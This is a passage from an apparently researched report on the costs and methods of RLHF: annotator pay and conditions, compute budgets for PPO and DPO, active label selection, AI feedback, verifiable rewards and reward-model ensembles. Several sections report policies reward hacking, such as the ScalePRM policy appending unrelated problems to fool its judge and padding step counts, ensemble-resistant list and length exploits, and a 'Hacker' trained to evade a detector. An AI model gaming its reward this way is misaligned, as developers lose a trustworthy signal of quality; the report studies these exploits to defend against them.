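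Pay for similar work varies widely by platform. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares advertised rates for roles open to US residents. In early December 2026, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the typical kind of work. In law, medicine and finance, rates ranged from $24 to $300 an hour, a 12.5-fold difference. That category is broad, so some of the difference must reflect different jobs. Even so, knowing that a project needs expert annotation isn't enough to estimate its budget.

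The average hourly rate seems to have stayed fairly stable while the amount of work grew. In January 2026, Mercor's website listed an average rate of $86 and daily payouts of about $2 million (Fortune, 2026). By November, the figures were $90 and more than $4 million. If both sets of figures are right, paid work rose from about 23,000 hours a day to about 44,000.

Mercor had gross revenue of 614 million dollars in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% came from developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind assistants such as ChatGPT. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports that in November Foody claimed annualised revenue of 3 billion dollars, which is the latest month's 250 million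 multiplied by twelve. Most of that revenue goes straight to contractors. Among older rivals, Surge AI took in over 1 billion dollars in 2024 and Scale AI 870 million, as Vinn and Hu (2025) reported for Reuters.

These sums cover more than comparisons, because data companies also sell example answers, scoring rubrics, benchmarks and simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) describes Mercor's business as evaluation, further training and practice environments, and says Mercor bought a company that had recreated hundreds of business applications for agents to use. Much of the experts' work is writing problems hard enough to make a model fail and then correcting its answer.

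The revenue is a poor guide to how many labels are produced. If Mercor's contractors did nothing but four-minute comparisons, their 44,000 hours a day would produce about 670,000 comparisons, enough to match Meta's whole Llama 2 collection in just over two days. That rate is hard to believe when AI judges have taken over much of the routine comparing.

### Working conditions and label quality

The formula gives clients an incentive to cut the minutes allowed for each task. The Turkish news site Bianet describes a communications specialist, whom it calls Victoria, who worked on a project for a leading AI developer. Soon after she started, the client sharply reduced the time for each task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. The project also tripled its workforce, so she spent unpaid hours refreshing a screen in the hope of getting a task. Her billed hours fell from 20 a week to a total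 of three over her last two weeks.

Rushing annotators can raise the total cost of labelling. Suppose a developer halves the time per judgment, which halves the cost of each label, but the error rate rises from 25% to 35%. By the $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule for label noise, the reward model then needs about 2.8 times as many labels, so the same information costs 39% more. An increase to 32% would cancel the saving. These error rates are invented, and Victoria's account includes no measurement of accuracy, but the break-even point is close enough to ordinary error rates that a developer should test how shorter tasks affect accuracy before adopting them.

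Time pressure may also lead most annotators to take the same shortcuts, such as judging by length or a confident tone, and buying more rushed labels would not correct that shared bias.

Changing instructions can also make labels contradict each other. Victoria described rubrics that kept shifting and team leaders who rarely answered questions about them. If annotators apply one rule in the second week and another in the fourth, a developer who pools both batches trains the reward model on contradictions that look like ordinary disagreement. When workers leave, a project loses the skill they have gained. Bai and colleagues thought their crowdworkers improved over the course of the project. Victoria quit after a little over two months. Another worker told Bianet that his team of 30 learned by email, without warning, that a project he had worked on for two years was over.

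These accounts come from two people, and annotators with steady work have less reason to talk to a reporter. But the complaints are common enough to have led to lawsuits. In April 2026, Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid time spent waiting for tasks. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report on US data workers, covers low wages, time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and inadequate training.

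Some annotators respond by using a chatbot to do the work. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught contractors using AI to critique AI, and it requires time-tracking software partly to prevent this. A developer who fails to detect AI-generated labels pays human rates for them. Worse, the developer may treat them as an independent check on an AI judge that has the same biases.

### Computing for one round

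As a rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and running one without training it takes about two. The estimates here assume that every model in the pipeline has 70 billion parameters and that prompts and answers are 500 tokens each. They also assume a GPU (the type of chip used for training) that rents for 3 dollars an hour and performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second, or a tenth as many when writing answers one token at a time.

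For PPO, take Fu and Xue's schedule of 256 answers at each of 3,000 steps, or 768,000 answers.

| Step | Operations per parameter per token | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Train the reward model once on 100,000 comparisons | 6 | 58 |
| PPO: write the answers | 2 | 411 |
| PPO: score them with the reference, reward and value models | 6 | 224 |
| PPO: update the policy and value model, one pass | 12 | 448 |

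The total is about 1,140 GPU-hours, or 3,400 dollars, and PPO accounts for nearly all of it. Generating answers takes more than a third of PPO's GPU-hours, although it involves the fewest operations. Making four passes over each batch instead of one would add about 1,300 GPU-hours. DPO on the same comparisons would take 78 GPU-hours, or around 230 dollars, based on six operations for the policy and two for the reference policy.

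DPO uses over 90% less computing than PPO, but this saves only about $3,200, while labelling costs at least $250,000. The memory DPO saves probably matters more to a small developer. Training a model with the usual optimiser takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, and holding one without training it takes 2. PPO trains two 70-billion-parameter models and holds two more, so it needs about 2.5 terabytes, or at least 32 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. DPO trains only one model, and if the reference model's probabilities are stored beforehand, it needs about 14 of these GPUs. Both figures leave out the working memory for each batch.

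The whole PPO round would take about 18 hours on 64 GPUs. A hundred people took four weeks to produce the labels for it, so computing seldom limits how often a developer can retrain.

### Computing for repeated rounds

Over repeated rounds of retraining, computing time grows faster for the reward model than for PPO. If each of four rounds adds 100,000 comparisons and the developer pools them all, the reward model trains on 100,000, then 200,000, 300,000 and 400,000, which takes ten times as much computing as the first round alone. PPO restarts from the original model and takes the same computing time in each round, so its total is four times that of the first round. Together, reward model training and PPO take about 4,900 GPU-hours, or 15,000 dollars. New labels for the four rounds cost 1 million dollars, even at the general rate with one annotator per pair.

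Real projects spend more, because PPO's settings need tuning and few training runs work the first time. Ten PPO runs per round would bring the four rounds to about 130,000 dollars. Salaries may well exceed that. Five engineers at 300,000 dollars a year each cost about 170,000 dollars over a single six-week contract. Without those salaries, splitting a fixed number of labels into more rounds would be nearly free.

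Computing could become more expensive than labelling if answers are long. A model that reasons at length may write 20,000 tokens per answer. With the same 768,000 answers, one PPO run would then take about 28,700 GPU-hours, or 86,000 dollars, not counting the extra computation for attention over longer text. Ten such runs would cost 860,000 dollars, over three times the price of 100,000 general comparisons. Labels would also become more expensive if annotators had to read all 20,000 tokens, which takes about an hour per answer at an ordinary reading speed.

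## Can the same result be reached with fewer human labels?

Developers can use fewer human labels by asking people to compare only informative pairs of answers, by having a language model judge most pairs, or by replacing preferences with checks such as a program's tests. The savings can be large, but each method adds its own errors, because the reward then depends on a model's estimate of its own uncertainty, the biases of an AI judge, or how much the tests cover.

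### Choosing which answers to compare

A reward model learns almost nothing from many comparisons. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute et al., 2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. If the two sampled answers are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", it hardly matters which one an annotator picks. A choice between "positive" and "Neutral" is much more useful.

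The Google DeepMind researchers tested how many labels a developer can save by choosing useful pairs of responses to compare. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts, with one comparison per prompt. Instead of human annotators, they used a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices. It drew each label at random from its Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the labels were noisy. The experiment compared four algorithms.

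| Algorithm | Model that writes the answers | Choice of pair | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | The starting model | Random | Reward model first, then policy, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic RLHF | The latest policy, replaced every 25,600 labels | Random | Both models retrained from their starting points every 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | The current policy | Random, from 16 answers | Small updates to both models after every 64 labels |
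| Information-directed exploration | The current policy | The most informative pair among 16 answers | As in online RLHF |

The researchers saved the offline policy at regular intervals and kept the version with the highest win rate on a set of test prompts, so the policy couldn't lose the comparison merely because it had trained for too long.

All four algorithms update the policy in a similar way. The reward model predicts the probability $p$ that one answer beats the other, and training reinforces that answer with a signal proportional to $p - \tfrac12$. At $p = 0.73$, the better answer gets +0.23 and the worse one −0.23. Earlier online methods improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, the "affirmative nudge", to every signal. A nudge of 0.01 would change these to +0.24 and −0.22, so training makes the policy's own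 answers slightly more probable overall. They show that the nudge works but do not establish why.

In the same study, online training without a reward model, as in online DPO, did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than the online method that used one. A separate reward model therefore saved labels here, probably partly because it also scored answers to prompts nobody had labelled. After each batch of 64 labels, the policy trained on those prompts and on 64 unlabelled ones.

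### Finding an informative pair

An ordinary reward model gives a 50% prediction both for two answers that people like equally and for two answers unlike those it was trained on. Information-directed exploration distinguishes these cases with 100 small networks, called heads, which sit on top of the same language model and score each answer separately. Each head adds the output of a fixed random network to that of a trained one. Training brings the heads' scores together on the kinds of answers it covers, but their random differences remain on other kinds. The heads add less than 5% to the model's parameters.

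The 16 answers to a prompt form 120 pairs. For each pair, every head predicts the probability that the labeler will choose the first answer, and the algorithm requests a label for the pair whose predictions vary most across heads. If every head predicts 50%, the variance is zero and the label would be a coin flip. If half the heads predict 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16 and a single label is evidence against half the heads.

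This method can miss errors that all the heads share, because every head scores an answer from the same internal representation in the language model. If that representation is nearly the same for a correct answer and a subtly wrong one, every head scores the two about equally, and the algorithm is unlikely to select the pair for labeling.

### Tenfold measured, a thousandfold projected

Information-directed exploration matched offline RLHF with fewer than 20,000 labels instead of 200,000. At four minutes per label and $20 an hour, that saves about $240,000 in annotators' pay. The saving comes from frequent updates, the nudge and the choice of pairs together, so choosing pairs alone would save less. The researchers say earlier work on active exploration had reported gains of two to five times.

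They also project that a million labels would match a billion offline labels, a 1,000-fold gain. To get this number, they fitted the win rate after $n$ labels with

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each algorithm. Under this formula, the number of offline labels needed to match $n$ chosen ones grows as a power of $n$. For the gain to rise from 10-fold at 20,000 labels to 1,000-fold at a million, that power must be about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the gain at a million would be only about 230-fold. The projection also extends the offline curve to 5,000 times the largest number of labels in the experiment. The tenfold gain is a measurement, but the thousandfold gain depends heavily on the fitted curves.

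The same simulator supplied the labels and evaluated the finished policies, so the experiment measures how quickly an algorithm learns that simulator's preferences, including its quirks. It can't show that people would prefer the result.

Real annotators may also find the selected pairs harder than random ones. If their error rate rises from 25% to 35%, the information per label falls from 0.25 to 0.09 units under the $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ rule for label noise, and a tenfold saving shrinks to about 3.6-fold.

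Updating after every 64 labels would also be awkward with human annotators. Collecting 20,000 labels would take about 313 batches. If 64 annotators each judged one pair per batch, the judging would take only 21 hours, but they would have to wait for every model update. The developer would also have little time to check a batch before training on it, which is the problem that led Ziegler and colleagues to recommend larger batches.

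### Why the logarithmic limit doesn't rule this out

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad and colleagues show that the attainable gain in gold reward grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, assuming that the pairs are chosen without any information about the rewards. Information-directed exploration does not meet this assumption, because earlier labels influence both the policy that writes the answers and the heads that select the pair. Such a method could therefore need only a tenth or a thousandth of the labels without contradicting the scaling law.

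Using earlier results to choose the next comparison can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. Suppose a developer wants to find the best of 100 answers to one prompt, and the labels are always right. If the developer must fix the list of pairs in advance, only comparing every pair guarantees finding the best answer, because any two answers might be the top two. That takes 4,950 comparisons. A knockout tournament, in which each result determines the next pairing, takes 99. With 1,000 answers, the numbers are 499,500 and 999. In principle, then, the saving can grow with the number of answers, in this case from 50-fold to 500-fold.

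A large saving in labels can also correspond to a small improvement in answers. On the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve, going from 20,000 to 200,000 comparisons raises the attainable gain by only 11%. A method that achieves an 11% larger gain with 20,000 labels would therefore count as ten times as efficient. The saving matters to the person paying for labels, but users may barely notice the improvement.

### When choosing pairs doesn't help

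A developer can select answers with uncertain rewards and still have annotators compare the wrong pair. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three answers, where A has a reward of 1 and B and C have a reward of 0. One existing method favours answers whose reward is uncertain relative to a fixed baseline. In the simplest case, that baseline is A. If nobody has compared A with anything yet, B and C both look uncertain, so the policy generates mostly B and C. Annotators then compare B with C, and their labels never show that A is better.

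Li and Yan prove that, with at least 16% probability, this method stays well short of the best policy for a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the maximum reward divided by $\beta$. If that ratio is 10, the method can be stuck for about 11,000 rounds. Always comparing new answers with the reference policy's can also fail, because the winner is predictable if the reference answers are bad enough. Li and Yan instead compare an answer from the current policy with one from the previous policy. Their guarantees cover a simplified setting with no prompts and a fixed list of answers.

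Information-directed exploration avoids the mismatch in the first example by measuring uncertainty about the exact pair it sends for labelling. But it can choose only among answers that the current policy generates, so it cannot send a good answer for labelling if the policy never samples it.

Random choice of what to label is also hard to beat when the policy generates its own answers. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared random and active choice in online DPO with the same number of labels. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters for harmlessness, helpfulness and instruction following. Active choice gave no consistent advantage in win rate, and each cycle of choosing, labelling and updating took about 20 times as long as with random choice.

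Active choice did help with one fragile model, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model that Oh and colleagues trained for harmlessness, using a safety reward model as the judge. Random choice lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by an average of 9.55 points, with a standard deviation of 15.90 across runs because only some runs collapsed. With active choice, accuracy hardly changed.

These results don't directly contradict the DeepMind experiment, because the two selection rules are very different. Oh and colleagues' method first picked the prompts where the policy was least certain what to write, then the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, which the policy already separates most clearly. DeepMind's method selects pairs on which many reward estimates disagree. Still, the negative result suggests that developers should compare any selection rule with random pairs from the current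 policy, not only with an old dataset.

### Labels from a language model

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces the human annotator with a language model. Developers give the model a prompt, two answers and instructions, then train on its choices. Anthropic introduced the term in its work on Constitutional AI. A 2026 review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, describes the change as replacing the probability that a person prefers an answer with the probability that the AI does. The result depends on how well the two probabilities match.

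The ratio of human to AI label prices has grown from about 11 in 2023 to more than 100 in 2026. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated 6 cents for an AI label and 67 cents for a human one. It based the human price on a cloud provider's rate of about 11 cents per 50 words and an example of 304 words. The estimate left out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI labelling. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives 2026 prices of less than 1 cent for an AI label and from about $1 to more than $10 for a human one.

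The statistical review concludes that AI feedback can match human feedback in quality on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. More detailed results in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* qualify this, because adding cheap AI labels to human labels didn't help. A policy trained on human feedback alone beat the fine-tuned starting model 74% of the time, or 67% after a correction for answer length. A policy trained on both human and AI feedback beat it 71% of the time, or 61% after the correction, and lost slightly more often than it won against the policy trained on human feedback alone.

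The judge's instructions also mattered. With a basic prompt, AI feedback produced a policy that beat the starting model 63% of the time. A detailed prompt that also asked the judge to reason before answering raised this to 67%. The improvement was the same size after the correction for length.

Lambert describes human data as "high-noise and low-bias". An AI judge tends to be low-noise and high-bias, since it will usually repeat a mistake on similar pairs. At a cent each, extra AI labels are an affordable way to reduce random errors, but they can't correct a judge's bias toward confident answers. Human data is biased too, though less so, since annotators favor longer answers and answers that agree with them.

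Lambert recommends AI feedback as the first thing to try for a new project, and expects larger operations to add human data eventually.

### Sending people only the doubtful pairs

If an AI judge is right about most pairs, people could check only the rest. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, built a system that tries to find those pairs. GPT-4o first labels the whole dataset, and a reward model learns from its labels. The system then sorts the pairs by how strongly the reward model agrees with each label:

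- Where the reward model agrees strongly, the system keeps GPT-4o's label.
- Where it disagrees strongly, the system reverses the label without asking anyone.
- People label pairs from the doubtful region next to the reversed ones.

The next reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that look reliable. Each round uses human labels for about 1% of the full dataset. After six or seven rounds, the latest reward model relabels everything.

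On Anthropic's dialogue comparisons, human labels for 6% of the data raised accuracy on held-out pairs from 74.7% to 89.6%. On Reddit summaries, labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The human labels and the way the system used them both mattered. In a test with a weaker AI labeller, accuracy on the dialogues reached 87.7% after five rounds. It stayed near 76% without human labels, and also with human labels but without the repeated rounds and filtering.

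The researchers then used each set of labels to train a 3-billion-parameter model with DPO. The table shows how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Labels used for DPO | Dialogues | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus human labels for 6–7% of pairs chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with human labels for 6–7% of pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
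| All human labels, after cleaning | 55.7% | 60.2% |
| All human labels, as collected | 51.0% | 59.4% |

RLTHF appears to beat full human labelling with about a fifteenth of the annotation, but its experiment used information that a new project wouldn't have. The researchers first trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed the labels that conflicted with its predictions, which were 25% of the dialogue labels and 20% of the summary labels. They treated the resulting labels as the truth and drew RLTHF's "human" labels from them. Those labels therefore contained information from the entire human dataset, including the 93–94% that RLTHF supposedly did not use.

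The researchers cleaned the datasets because both contain many labelling errors, which are mixed in with the difficult pairs that RLTHF sends to people. Cleaning also improved the DPO policies. But real annotators would make many of their mistakes on the difficult pairs. An annotator who is right 60% of the time on doubtful pairs provides 0.04 units of information per label, compared with 0.25 at 75% accuracy. The targeted approach clearly beat random checking with clean labels, but the experiment doesn't show that 6–7% would be enough with ordinary labels.

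The table also gives some support to plain AI feedback. GPT-4o's labels did almost as well as the original human labels, with win rates 1.8 points lower on dialogues and 0.2 points lower on summaries. Each win rate comes from 4,000 test prompts and has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so either gap could be due to chance.

### Millions of labels

Cheap AI labels also let developers build datasets too large to label by hand. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, of which 26 million passed curation. People checked quality in the first stage, and language models then followed their guidance on a much larger scale. One four-minute human judgment of each curated pair would cost about $35 million at $20 an hour. AI labels for the same pairs would cost under $260,000 at less than a cent each.

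The resulting reward models have between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The 1.7-billion-parameter model beat the best earlier 70-billion-parameter reward model on average over seven benchmarks, and the 8-billion-parameter model ranked first among open reward models on all seven. The curated data also outperformed existing preference datasets. With good labels, a small reward model can therefore beat a much larger one, at least on benchmarks, though Malik and colleagues found that a high benchmark score doesn't reliably predict PPO results.

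### How policies exploit AI judges

A policy can exploit an AI judge used during training, as it can any other learned reward. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, policies trained for harmlessness against a small, older judge often won more than 90% of comparisons scored by that judge, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Training against an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 judge gave lower win rates and reduced benchmark accuracy less. A better judge seems to make exploitation harder, but choosing between the judges by win rate alone would have favored the weaker one.

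In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) built a process reward model, which judges every step of a mathematical solution instead of only the answer. Human labels for this are expensive, and the best-known dataset needed 800,000 of them to cover 12,000 problems. The researchers instead had a 32-billion-parameter model check each solution 16 times and kept the majority verdict on each step. These verdicts matched the researchers' own on 89% of steps, compared with 76% for a single check. The team then trained a 14-billion-parameter judge on the majority verdicts and used it as the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy.

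In early runs, the policy attempted the problem it was given and then appended an unrelated problem that it could solve. The judge evaluated the appended problem and gave full marks. With judges that checked each solution step, the average reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero. A judge that gave only a final verdict seemed to work until training step 400, when accuracy collapsed. The researchers stopped this by giving no reward to a solution with more than one final answer or with any text after the answer.

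Other exploits came from the formula that turned verdicts into rewards. One version gave 60% of the reward for the final verdict and 40% for the share of steps judged correct. Under that formula, a failed solution with one bad step out of five gets $0.4 \times 4/5 = 0.32$. If the policy splits the good steps until there are 20 steps in total, it gets $0.4 \times 19/20 = 0.38$ for the same failure. The policy learned to do this, solving one problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, with simple additions spread over several lines.

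Another formula divided the reward for each step by the number of steps, which led the policy to put the whole solution into one step. Rewarding agreement among the policy's own 16 answers also failed, because after 150 training steps the policy gave the same wrong answer every time.

With the format rules and a reward based only on the final verdict, the policy trained with the best judge averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 34.5% before reinforcement learning and 43.9% when the reward came from known correct answers. AI judges can therefore provide useful rewards, but the researchers found these exploits in a subject where they could check the answers. In a subject without an answer key, researchers could mistake near-perfect rewards for success.

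### Tests, exact answers and rubrics

Some tasks need no preference labels. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer. For mathematics, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. For coding tasks, it can depend on whether the model's code passes a set of tests. A program can also check simple instructions, such as a word limit. These checks don't go out of date as the policy changes, because each is tied to a prompt and works on any answer to it.

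Programmatic checks apply only where somebody can say in advance what counts as correct. No short program can tell whether a condolence letter is tactful or whether a summary picked out the right points. Even in mathematics, an exact-answer check gives full reward to a solution that reaches the right number through two mistakes that cancel out.

A written rubric extends the idea to answers that a program can't check. An expert lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, a language model decides whether each item is present, and the reward is the total of the points for the items it finds. For a question about a headache after a fall, a rubric might give 4 points for advising urgent care if the person becomes confused, give 2 for asking about blood thinners, and subtract 3 for recommending aspirin.

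People still have to write the problems, reference answers, tests and rubrics. Suppose experts paid $111 an hour write 5,000 rubrics and spend half an hour on each. This would cost about $278,000, enough to pay for 37,500 expert comparisons at four minutes each. But a PPO run that samples 768,000 answers would use each rubric about 154 times, and later runs could use it again. This reuse saves the most for prompts that stay relevant for a long time.

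A rubric narrows the AI judge's task, though the judge is still needed. Deciding whether an answer mentions blood thinners is easier than deciding which of two answers is better, and an expert can check the decision quickly. But a policy can earn the points by mentioning every likely item, even if the advice doesn't make sense as a whole. It also earns no points for qualities the expert forgot to list.

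Coded checks have the same gap between what they measure and what the developer wants. If the only test of a sorting program is the list 3, 1, 2, a program that always prints 1, 2, 3 passes. Wen and colleagues' programming reward had the same weakness because it used only two tests per problem.

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that reinforcement learning produced reward hacking at rates of 42% to 55%. Adding a KL penalty that preserves the model's usual persona cut the rate to at most 0.2% under every system prompt tested, without losing the gains in accuracy. In separate fine-tuning experiments on code, they counted a solution as reward hacking if it passed the visible tests but failed held-out ones. A developer who wants to catch such solutions has to pay for a second set of tests and keep it out of training.

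## Can a reward model be made harder to exploit without new labels?

A developer can make a reward model harder to exploit without buying more comparisons by combining several reward models or by training a detector for answers that get more reward than they deserve. In experiments, these methods reduce reward hacking, sometimes by a lot. But they rely on disagreement between models or on known kinds of exploit, so they can't show what people prefer in cases the comparisons never covered.

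### Combining several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The seed sets the starting values of the new final layer and the order of the training data. The models give similar scores to familiar answers but can disagree on unfamiliar ones, like the heads in information-directed exploration, so an error in one model may be absent from the others.

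Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac1k\sum_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{penalised}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_k).$$

Suppose three reward models score a good answer and a hacked one, and only the first model has the error that the hacked answer exploits. With invented scores and $\lambda = 0.5$, the results are:

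| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Penalised mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Hacked answer | 4.0 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 1.3 | −0.2 | −0.53 |

The hacked answer still has the higher mean, but its lead is 0.3 points instead of the 3 points it had under the first model. The good answer has the higher minimum and the higher penalised mean. However, taking the minimum can also penalise excellent answers. One with scores of 3.0, 3.0 and 0.5 would have a minimum of 0.5 and rank below the good answer.

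Taking the minimum score also requires the models to share a zero point, which Bradley-Terry training doesn't provide. If one model scored every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others did, its score would always be the minimum, and the ensemble would behave like a single model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this by adding a small training penalty that pulls the sum of each pair's two scores towards zero.

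### Five reward models against one

Coste and colleagues followed Gao and colleagues' design. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts, and in one version of the data the researchers flipped 25% of the labels. They then trained five reward models of 44 million parameters each and optimised a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against them.

With best-of-$n$ sampling up to $n = 12{,}500$, the ensembles ended with up to about 30% more gold reward than single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% more when they were noisy. The minimum and the penalised mean showed no overoptimisation in this range, which ends at 8.4 nats, but the plain mean did when the labels were noisy.

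Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty of 0.2, which substantially lowered the gold reward. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean reward, but only about 20% under the variance penalty. So the policy trained on the mean had been moving towards answers on which the models disagreed, and the variance penalty largely prevented this.

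Coste and colleagues found little benefit from ensembles of more than four reward models. Ensembling added to the gains from larger reward models and more data. They left open whether ensembles also help when a developer keeps retraining on new comparisons. In a later simulation by Wolf and colleagues, combining reward models from successive rounds made little difference when the reward models were small.

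### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using real human comparisons. They suspected that reward models built on the same pretrained model would make the same mistakes, so they pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, varying only the random seed within each size. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

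These models were almost equally accurate on held-out pairs, with a standard deviation of about a percentage point or less. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

On Reddit summaries, best-of-$n$ with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that shared pretraining, and to 90% with five that were pretrained separately. Averaging the ensemble's scores usually worked about as well as more cautious ways of combining them, which had a slight advantage only at the smaller model sizes.

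In some runs, PPO overoptimised even ensembles of separately pretrained reward models. PaLM 2, a language model used as a judge and not trained on the comparisons, also detected more reward hacking than a larger reward model that was trained on them. The larger model may have shared some of the proxies' errors, which would explain the difference.

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five exploits that persisted even with ensembles. In the dialogue data, about 8% of both chosen and rejected replies contained lists, but after PPO against the ensemble, roughly 50% of replies did. Summaries doubled in length, as did the longest sequence they shared with the source. When the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid mistakes.

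The ensemble failed to prevent these behaviors because its members gave them similar scores. Ensembles tend to be uncertain near the boundary between better and worse answers, but they can be too confident far from the training data, where every member may extrapolate in the same direction.

The earlier example of answer length, where gold reward peaks at 200 words, shows how badly this can go. Suppose five straight-line reward models agree at 100 words and have slopes of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 points per extra hundred words. Their minimum keeps rising with length forever. At $d$ hundred words past 100, the mean has risen by $2d$ and the variance is $0.02d^2$, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the penalised reward changes by

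$$2d - 0.01d^2.$$

This peaks at $d = 100$, or 10,100 words. The variance penalty does eventually stop the policy, but about 9,900 words too late.

### One model instead of several

An ensemble of reward models that share a pretrained base model costs much less than labelling. Under the report's earlier assumptions of 70-billion-parameter models and 100,000 comparisons, four extra reward models add about 230 GPU-hours of training and 300 of scoring in one PPO run, or roughly $1,600. If each extra model were pretrained separately, the four pretraining runs, at an assumed 15 trillion tokens each, would cost over $50 million, far more than the labels.

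Researchers have looked for ways to get an ensemble's benefit from one model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) put three linear scoring heads on a single 1.3-billion-parameter model. Under PPO, this gave gold reward similar to that of three complete reward models. The shared model needed one pass through the data, while each member of the full ensemble trained for three. But because the heads share a representation, none of them can give different scores to responses that the representation fails to distinguish.

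Weight averaging involves training several complete reward models and averaging their parameters into one model, so scoring takes no more compute than with a single reward model. This can smooth out errors peculiar to one training run, though it isn't equivalent to averaging the models' scores, because a language model isn't a linear function of its parameters. The best-known version is WARM, from 2024.

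Fu and Xue's UMM-RM does the merging inside a single model. It copies each selected feed-forward layer into eight "experts". One expert is always active, and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training on comparisons, UMM-RM averages each set of experts back into one ordinary layer. The always-active expert gets 75% of the weight, and the others share the remaining 25% in proportions fitted on 1,000 of the training pairs.

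They tested this on a 1.1-billion-parameter model against an ordinary reward model, ensembles of four, and WARM with three models. The versions with four and six active experts generally reached higher gold reward during PPO than the ensembles or WARM. Training took about two hours, compared with one for the ordinary reward model and four for the ensemble. Scoring was as fast as with the ordinary model, while the ensemble was four times slower.

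The advantage over ensembles in answer quality was smaller. With six active experts, the policy won 22.0% of comparisons with the mean ensemble's policy, lost 17.6%, and tied the rest. With four, it won 11.8% and lost 17.1%. Gold reward still fell after its peak. When the researchers reduced the always-active expert's weight to 10%, ordinary reward hacking returned, so a developer would need some outside judgment of quality to choose this weight.

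### Training a detector against a hacker

Beigi and colleagues object that such defences stay fixed while the policy keeps finding new exploits. Their Adversarial Reward Auditing (2026) first trains two models against each other. A policy called the Hacker is trained to get high scores from a frozen reward model. A small network called the Auditor uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability, $A$, that an answer is genuine. The Hacker's reward also increases with $A$, which pushes it towards exploits that are hard to detect.

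The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are chosen answers from the comparisons, which the researchers also checked with a measure of correctness for the task. The exploits come from the Hacker, but some of its high-scoring answers may be good. The researchers therefore rate each one by

$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ is how far the Hacker's answer scores above the chosen answer, divided by the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers. $C$ is near 1 if the Hacker's answer and the chosen answer differ from the rejected answer in the same direction inside the reward model. If the rejected, chosen and Hacker answers score 1, 2 and 4, then $G = 2$. The rating is then 0.2 if $C = 0.9$ and 1.6 if $C = 0.2$. At the higher rating, the answer looks much more like an exploit.

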